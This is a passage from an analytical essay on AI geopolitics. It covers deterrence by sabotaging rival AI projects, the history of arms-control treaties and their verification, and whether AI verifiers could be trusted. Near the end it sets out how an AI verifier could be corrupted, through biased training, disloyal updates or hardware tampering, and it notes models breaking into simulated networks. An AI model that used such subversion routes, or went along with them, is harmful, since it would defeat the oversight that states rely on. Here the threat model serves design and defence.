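If nobody can punish a winner, rivals could try to stop it from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter one another by threatening to wreck any AI project aimed at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

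1. Spying on the developers.
2. Covertly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Destroying them with missiles or other physical attacks.
5. Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this situation, because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and saboteurs could still get in. They recommend that rivals make their escalation ladders clear, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a site that only serves consumers. AI verifiers might eventually carry out those inspections without exposing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

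The threat to stop a project deters it only if the threat would succeed nearly every time. If dominance is worth 100 a year, a rival must have a 98% chance of finding and stopping the project. A rival that finds 95% of projects and wrecks 90% of those stops only about 86%. Slow projects are easier to deter because a rival has more chances to stop them. With a 70% chance in each of three years, it would stop a project about 97% of the time. Faster AI development would remove some of those chances.

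Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many attacks, but this is another weakness of covert sabotage. A government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing from it, and one that suspects sabotage after every failed run may retaliate for an accident.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, says that Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and two other critics doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. The article replies that spies and military hackers routinely prepare to disrupt rivals' technology. Such preparation makes it likely that a president would have the option, but it is weaker evidence that he would use it against a nuclear power while his advisers still disagreed about how much the technology mattered.

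Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organization. AI Frontiers reports that they called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but it justifies the threats as self-defence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to prepare to withstand rivals' AI-enabled military power, whoever leads the race. A state that could withstand that power would have less reason to attack first.

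### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

All these arguments assume that AI could make one state dominant. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could make a state dominant over a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon on its first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

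Small failure rates make a disarming strike very risky. If a state has 200 launchers and its rival has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the rival will destroy all 200 only about 13% of the time. That figure assumes each launcher's fate is independent of the others, but a single flaw in the defender's command system could disable many launchers together.

Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they think AI can do. They have been hearing alarming predictions. For example, RAND's Jim Mitre told a Senate committee that AI might produce the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). In the earlier example, an 11% suspicion was enough to start a war, whether or not the weapon could have worked.

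Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast the AI race should go. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks haste makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Powell's result supports Brundage on speed, because the same shift in power is more likely to lead to war if it happens faster. Debs and Monteiro's result supports Kreps on openness. Together, the two results suggest that a slow, open race would be safer than a fast or secret one.

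### Promising restraint before winning

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals in advance, but Patell and Guest warn that any penalty for breaking its word has to outweigh the gain. In the yearly example, dominance is worth 10 a year, 7 more than compliance. That gain comes to 70 in all, while the whole agreement is worth only 30, so the state would have to stake more than twice what the agreement was worth to it.

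Patell and Guest outline three ways the United States could raise the penalty or make an attack impossible:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy them if Washington broke its word. But a state with powerful AI might not miss the chips, or might be able to seize them.
- **Active shields.** These weapons could fire only after an enemy attacked, or would switch off on crossing a border. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and both sides would have reason to fool their sensors.
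- **Automatic degradation.** A monitoring system could cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar rule, under which a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could leave the country defenceless.

Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept them today. Easier steps include giving Congress more control over covert action and first strikes. No single step would reassure a rival convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

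But rivals are probably not sure. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage, a 50% chance that A would get it first, and a 40% chance that A would then use it to leave B with nothing. The combined chance is 10%, just below the 11% at which B would attack. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war even if B doesn't fully believe A's promise.

A rival can also help by taking precautions of its own. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that limits a rising state's gains by means short of war. It finds that this makes false friendliness less rewarding, so real cooperation becomes more convincing. In the model, the declining state can avoid preventive war even during large power shifts, unless it already knows that the two sides' goals conflict.

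### Speed against stakes

Advanced AI could make lasting agreements both harder to keep and more valuable. Faster shifts in power make war more likely in Powell's model, but states have more reason to avoid a more destructive war.

In the example, the leap to 0.8 leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 24% of the benefits. If A were instead about to gain complete dominance without any loss to itself, B could expect at most this year's benefits in peace, so it would fight unless war would destroy more than 83% of all the benefits. A nuclear war might well do that. B would then submit, but the resulting peace would not be the fair settlement that supporters of a grand bargain hope for.

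A government may also have options short of all-out war. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might try a limited cyberattack or conventional strike on data centres, expecting the conflict to stay small. High stakes do little to prevent such an attack if leaders think they can contain the conflict.

Uncertainty about who will win gives states a reason to sign a bargain, but not a way to enforce it once they know the winner. Uncertainty can also delay a war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reports that models in which states foresee every power shift predict too much war, because real governments have to estimate those shifts.

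Speed seems to be the stronger effect if a short lead can become decisive. The most promising agreements would then keep leads small from the start, as Chadefaux suggests, because they would not depend on the winner's restraint. Governments would have to reach these agreements while the leading state still feared losing.

### How fast leads open and close

A lead matters most if the leader advances faster than rivals can copy its advances. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a leap might happen if one owner ran 10,000 copies of an AI system that could do first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade's advances would take a year, and a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

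The rival might start the same process six months later and close the gap again. The leader would have to turn its better models into weapons, and use them, before that happened. Building factories and testing weapons may take longer than the research. RAND argues that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it coped better with accidents and disruption. An article in Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line. These arguments and scenarios don't measure how long leads last.

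Researchers could measure how long a country takes to match a rival's dangerous capability. If that lag stayed short while AI took over more of the research, a sudden decisive lead would look less likely. If it grew from months to years, preventive war would become a more serious danger. Armies would also have to record how long they took to turn each new capability into a working weapon.

Nuclear powers could test Fearon's claim by having one team hide their own submarines and mobile launchers while another used AI to hunt for them. If the hunters kept missing a few, a disarming strike would still be reckless. Governments could also test deterrence by sabotage by attacking their own data centres and timing the recovery. A training run that resumed within a week would show that the threat was too weak to stop a determined rival.

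## How long verified agreements have lasted

Agreements that lasted for centuries would depart sharply from the record of arms control. The American-Russian treaty on missile defences stayed in force for 30 years, the one on intermediate-range missiles for 31, and the one on long-range nuclear weapons for 15. Some arms agreements fail because a party cheats in secret, or because nobody punishes a party caught cheating. Others end because a party lawfully withdraws or their term runs out. Better detection would directly help only against secret cheating.

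### Secret cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, but within about two years of signing it founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

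In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked about the outbreak the following year, and Moscow blamed infected meat. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

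AI analysis might have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme years earlier, for example by comparing where the Sverdlovsk victims lived and worked with the wind direction on the day of the leak. But Moscow controlled those records, and analysts can't tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant by satellite. After the programme was exposed, Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the three governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military ones.

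The convention has been in force for 51 years, two decades longer than the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted. A treaty's age is therefore a poor measure of whether its members comply.

### Cheating that went unpunished

Inspection worked very well for years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. By mid-1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each watched the other. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

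The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. According to American officials, Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a violation until analysts put the two together. AI might make such connections sooner, but the United States made this one without it and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile. Five years of complaints and minor sanctions did not persuade it to give the missile up. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, both because of the violation and because the treaty did not limit China's missiles.

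Inspectors also caught North Korea, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, understating how often it had separated plutonium. The IAEA discovered this in 1992 by analysing samples from the country's nuclear plant. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors.

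In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty after all, and claimed that only one day remained of its earlier notice period. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Unpunished cheating does not always destroy an agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that other states did not rush to build nuclear weapons after North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty stayed in force for more than twelve years after Moscow admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar was a breach.

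### Leaving by the rules

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty when nobody was accusing Russia of a serious violation. It wanted to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited, to protect against countries such as North Korea and Iran. President Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Satellite monitoring had worked until the end, but it could not keep in the treaty a government that openly wanted different terms.

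Japan had left the naval treaties in much the same way. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed it 60% of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States, and many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934. In 1937, when the limits no longer applied, it began building the battleship Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000. Some signatories had cheated on the tonnage of their ships, but this did not end the system.

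Governments may abandon a verification agreement even if they value verification. The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. Russia restricted some of the flights, including those over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. These breaches were very easy to detect, since the crews that Russia turned away knew about them at once. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left that November, and Russia left a year later. Egel and Vaynman think Washington gave up more than it gained, because the flights had provided critical information about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014 that it could share without exposing its spies.

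Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that secret breaches are less risky for governments that face no opposition parties or free press. He also argues that cheating can signal that the military balance has shifted since the parties signed, in which case keeping the agreement may require new terms. A verifier could report the shift, but the parties would still have to negotiate them.

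### The end of New START

New START could not have lasted much longer even if both sides had complied perfectly. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) says it had a ten-year term from 2011 and allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Most of its verification had ended before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine. Both sides then stopped exchanging data, and some observers began to call it a "zombie" treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* recalls.

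Even without inspections, American officials judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded New START's warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. This possible excess had little to do with the treaty's end.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which would have run out in August.

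Such promises are hard to check. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis argues that without verification or agreed definitions, either side can do more or less what it wants. An American submarine could return to port and leave with more warheads without Russia knowing. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every available warhead, though it considers that highly unlikely.

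The leaders of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons at a three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, with or without China.

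In one slightly hopeful sign, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any arms control talks. But the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had a formal dialogue since 2010, and the Arms Control Association complains in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the dialogue has produced no tangible results. As of December, no negotiations on nuclear limits were under way in any format.

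### The agreements that have lasted

The Rush–Bagot agreement between Britain and the United States has lasted since 1817 without inspectors. The two countries had raced to build warships on the Great Lakes during the War of 1812. They agreed that each would keep only four ships on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain combined, none of them over 100 tons or with more than one cannon. Anyone on shore could see a larger warship.

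The rivalry continued after 1817, and both countries kept building forts near the border for decades. In 1843 the United States launched a warship of nearly 600 tons on Lake Erie, and Britain protested. In 1864, after Confederate agents had mounted raids from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would leave the agreement, but it withdrew the notice before it took effect. The two countries settled their main disputes in 1871. The agreement lasted partly because later governments on both sides interpreted its limits loosely, allowing training ships and armed patrol boats.

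The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and lets members with full voting rights inspect any station at any time. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in early 1964, when Moscow was still refusing most inspections at home. The trade-off between transparency and security was as easy as it could be in Antarctica, because the stations held almost no military secrets and neither country badly wanted a base there.

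The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water is a more demanding case, because it has survived some very tense years between Washington and Moscow. Sensors could detect most of the banned tests from far away. But the treaty allowed underground tests, so both countries kept developing new warheads.

These three agreements probably lasted mostly because none required a great power to give up something it considered vital. All three involved rivals for at least part of their history, and outsiders could check each one without learning many secrets, so the cases don't support a simple choice between verification and the absence of rivalry as the explanation. Satellites could also check the ABM Treaty fairly easily, but it ended once one party badly wanted the missile defenses it banned.

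### Survival statistics

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced a larger sample of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. That average leaves out the organizations that survived, so it is not a life expectancy. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

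Security organizations did worst, with a risk of ending without a successor about 80% higher than that of economic organizations. The difference is not statistically clear if mergers and replacements also count as endings. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 did not survive the First World War and the decade after it. The 16 included both security organizations but only two of the 19 technical ones. Bodies such as the Universal Postal Union carried on because every country still needed to send letters. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies external shocks as a leading factor.

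These figures apply only loosely to arms treaties. The count includes only organizations with at least three member states and a permanent office, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. Those three and the Washington naval treaty were in force for an average of about 22 years, close to the 23 years for dead organizations, but four treaties are far too few for the similarity to mean much.

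States withdraw from international organizations less often than one might think from the news. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organizations, with no recent rise. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas were sceptical that withdrawals generally cause organizations to end.

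A treaty between two states is more fragile than one among many because a single withdrawal ends it. Neither the United States nor Russia has returned to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties.

### Whether treaties change what states do

A treaty can last for decades without making much difference, since governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in some weapon and 20 are determined to build it. If 76 of the uninterested states and 4 of the determined ones sign a treaty banning it, and the treaty has no effect on anyone, 5% of its members will build the weapon, compared with 80% of the states outside it. The treaty will look extremely effective, even though the difference comes entirely from which states signed.

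In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway. They added that agreements demanding larger changes would need stronger enforcement. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this problem in a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such corrections depend on estimating what each state would have wanted without the treaty, which nobody can observe directly.

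The effects of the INF Treaty are easier to see, because it required both sides to destroy missiles they had recently built and deployed, and inspectors watched them do it. Gorbachev might have scrapped some Soviet missiles anyway, but he is unlikely to have invited American inspectors to count them without a treaty.

### How many failures better detection would have prevented

The table gives rough guesses of the chance that much better detection, with no change in enforcement, would have prevented each failure.

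| Agreement | In force | Main reason for failure | Chance that better detection would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 1923–1936 | Lawful withdrawal by Japan | Near zero |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Lawful withdrawal by the United States | Near zero |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Secret Soviet cheating | 50% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea) | 1985–2003 for North Korea | Detected cheating, then withdrawal | 20% |
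| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Detected cheating, then withdrawal | 20% |
| Open Skies Treaty | Since 2002, now without the United States or Russia | Open breaches, then withdrawal | Near zero |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Suspension, then expiry | Near zero |

The Soviet biological programme gets the highest figure because Moscow might have abandoned or shrunk it if Western governments had exposed it in the 1970s. Earlier evidence might also have stopped the Russian missile before Moscow had invested much in it, or North Korea's uranium programme while it was small. These guesses add up to 0.9 failures prevented out of seven, or about one in eight. Doubling every guess raises this only to about one in four.

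The count probably understates the value of detection. It can't include undiscovered cheating, and Iraq hid a large nuclear programme from inspectors until 1991. It also leaves out agreements that states never reached. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also discussed banning underground nuclear tests, but the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Sensors that could reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake might have settled the dispute. Better detection may therefore do more to help states reach agreements than to preserve existing ones, which fits the modest view of AI better than the ambitious one.

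### What the record implies about AI enforcers

The record is strong evidence that AI verifiers alone could not make peace permanent. Monitoring was already good enough in most of these cases, but the agreements still ended because a government wanted to leave and was able to.

The record of past treaties is much weaker evidence about AI enforcers. No arms treaty has had an enforcer strong enough to stop a great power from leaving. The ABM Treaty would have ended as it did whether or not such an enforcer could work, so its end barely changes the odds that one could. The record cannot support AI enforcers either, since nobody has tried one. Their supporters have to rely on engineering arguments, such as those in *AGI and Lock-in*.

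The European Commission of the Danube came slightly closer to being an independent enforcer. European powers founded it in 1856 to keep the lower river open to ships. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes, it had its own vessels, police and courts, collected its own fees, and issued binding rules without its members' approval. It survived the First World War, though the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey. It dissolved in 1939 when the balance of power in eastern Europe shifted again. Its independence probably helped it last 83 years, but it could police only ships, not its members' armies, a weakness that an AI enforcer with overwhelming force would not have.

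History is more informative about what governments will agree to. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties all let a party leave on six months' notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three. Governments wrote these clauses even when they expected the other side to comply, because they wanted to be free to respond to unforeseen events. They would have to give up that freedom to accept a permanent enforcer.

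Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement than other organizations. This is mildly encouraging, but it has the same selection problem as the evidence on compliance, because states that dislike tough enforcement may never join. Also, none of those organizations could use force to keep a great power in.

A permanent settlement would also have to allow for change. Rush–Bagot lasted while its parties quietly reinterpreted it, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organizations with broad purposes tend to outlive narrow ones, probably because they can adapt. States often threaten to withdraw from agreements to get outdated terms revised. An enforcer that made withdrawal impossible would remove that pressure, so its designers would have to provide another way to revise the terms. A powerful state could use an overly easy revision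 process to escape the agreement, but if revision were too hard, the enforcer might spend centuries imposing limits that no longer made anyone safer.

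## Who controls the inspectors and the AI that replaces them

Rivals who sign an agreement need somebody to check compliance, and whoever controls the checker has power over them all. A state has captured a monitoring body if it can steer where the inspectors look, what they report or who sees their data. It can gain this control without bribing anyone. Inspectorates borrow experts from governments, and many of those experts later return to the same governments. A large contributor can threaten to stop paying. A body without its own satellites or spies relies on its members for leads, so those members can choose which suspicions it pursues. The states that write the mandate decide which questions the inspectors may answer. The findings usually go to a council of governments, which can ignore an honest report or use it as an excuse for something it already wanted to do.

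### Spies among the technicians in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Both did well in difficult conditions. According to the UN panel report in Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, UNSCOM accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles of banned range, and the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes had gone.

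UNSCOM had to borrow much of its equipment and expertise. Time reported that an inspector persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply scanners for listening to Iraqi security units, and that the British helped with deciphering. UNSCOM's leaders knew their inspectors were eavesdropping on Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons.

They apparently did not know about a second operation, which Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reconstructed from unnamed officials and documents. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 relay stations began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept Iraqi army communications, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. American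 officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and judged discovery unlikely. One said Washington did not want to rely on a multinational body for access.

Rolf Ekeus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. But American spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. In January, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials had described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspectors' work.

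For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and it had a lot to fear from spies. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office that concealed its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein's life, while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office, his palaces or similar sites. UNSCOM's inspectors left on 16 December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and never returned. *Spies in UNSCOM*, an article in the left-wing Australian weekly Green Left, mentions reports that planners used UNSCOM's data to choose targets.

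Amorim's panel proposed that the UN employ inspectors directly where it could, find them long-term independent funding and do more of its own laboratory analysis. It also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The panel was not very neutral, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, as Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

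In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, whose staff would be international civil servants. The UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. The resolution, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* (1999), made Iraq liable for the inspectors' full costs. If the council suspended sanctions and the chief inspector then reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the council decided otherwise. This rule made the chief inspector's findings harder to ignore, but it also gave governments more reason to influence them.

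The new inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no proof that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, and the United States and its allies invaded anyway. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996. The reforms had made the inspectorate more independent but could not make the United States wait for its conclusions.

### A quarrel among the inspectors over Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged.

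The OPCW team's mandate was to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used one, probably chlorine. Two months later a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, concluded that the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air. In a leaked email from June 2018, another inspector complained that a redacted draft of the team's interim report misrepresented the facts. Russia, Syria and some Western critics argued that managers had silenced their own experts to justify the air strikes.

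The OPCW ordered an inquiry into the leaks. Its report, released in February 2020, found that Henderson had never belonged to the team and had played only a minor supporting role, and that the other inspector had never gone to Douma and had left the organization before most of the analysis. Henderson disputed this account of his role. Because the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality, it could not settle the scientific argument.

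In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let the organization identify attackers. Its new team concluded in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also investigated the claim that the attack was staged and found nothing concrete to support it. Russia and Syria rejected the finding and the team's right to make it. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, three medics who had treated the victims told Agence France-Presse that the government's officials had pressured them into giving false testimony.

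The evidence strongly supports the OPCW's conclusion, but its critics found a real weakness in the process. The same organization decided which experts to listen to and had to defend the result. If it had published Henderson's assessment with a detailed reply, the charge of a cover-up would have been harder to make.

### Iran and the missing uranium

In May 2025 the IAEA reported that it could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful, mainly because Iran had not credibly explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. It found no credible signs of a current, structured weapons programme. On 12 June its board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement (Rauf, 2025, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined.

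Iran accused the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, of giving Israel an excuse for war. He replied that his warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for it (Stickings 2025). Iran also alleged that the agency shared data with Israel, a charge Robinson repeats in *The IAEA and OPCW*. These accusations do not prove that anyone had captured the agency, whose report was fairly cautious, but an attacker can use even an honest report to justify war.

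Some critics blamed software. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025) says that programs from Palantir, an American company with many police and military customers, heavily influenced the agency's $50 million system for analysing information. Grossi answered that AI helps sort information but inspectors draw the conclusions, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi*, an automated summary of a public meeting. An AI that drew the conclusions itself would probably cause more suspicion than one that only sorts information.

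After the strikes, Iran passed a law restricting cooperation and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections, but Iran suspended most cooperation when Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions later that month. The IAEA had still inspected many of the undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025). It stopped all fieldwork when war broke out again in February 2026. In June it told its board that it had just managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

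The International Atomic Energy Agency has not been able to verify 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, which is a short step from weapons grade. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. After Iran and the United States reached a preliminary agreement in June 2026, the two governments gave different accounts of whether inspectors would get in, according to *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs ‘very strong’ verification*.

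In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked for assurance that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

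Iran is still legally required to account for its uranium, and it may be hiding some. But it reasonably fears revealing where the uranium is, because anyone who found out could bomb it. A trustworthy AI verifier on secrecy-preserving hardware might confirm that all 440.9 kilograms were still there without revealing the location. It could not guarantee an end to the bombing, which Iran says it wants first.

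### What an AI verifier would change

An AI verifier has no salary, family or home government that someone could use to influence it. It could watch 300 cameras all night without tiring, and its operators could delete it after each inspection. It might also help with disputes like the one over Douma, because it could start again, unlike human experts who have defended an answer in public. Both sides could give fresh copies of the AI the same evidence, with and without Henderson's assessment, and see whether the conclusion changed.

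But several groups of people would have power over it:

| Who | What they could do | Partial safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The developers who train it | Teach it to overlook certain evidence | Joint training, and testing by both sides |
| The states that supply its data | Omit records or forge them | Independent sensors and random visits |
| The owners of its hardware | Steal secrets or change its answers | Sealed computers that both sides guard |
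| The engineers who update it | Replace a trusted version with a disloyal one | Approval of every change by both sides |
| The governments that set its questions | Keep it away from the subject that matters | An agreed way to add questions |

The American technicians in Iraq controlled the relays but not the inspectors' judgment, whereas someone who tampered with an AI verifier's training would change the inspector itself. A single bad update could compromise every copy of the verifier at once. A spy agency would have to recruit 500 human inspectors one at a time, and any of them might report the approach.

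Refusing all updates would also be risky, because the verifier would fall behind new ways of hiding things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably get current AI systems to follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that this might be extremely difficult with much more capable systems. States may therefore have to choose between a verifier they understand and one that can keep up with what it inspects.

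A state could also break into the verifier's computers. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that leading models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, so a closely guarded verifier might be harder to break into, and its guards could use the same models to find weaknesses first. Disconnecting the verifier from outside networks would help a lot, but evidence and updates would still have to get in, and either could carry an attack.

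### Why identical copies fail together

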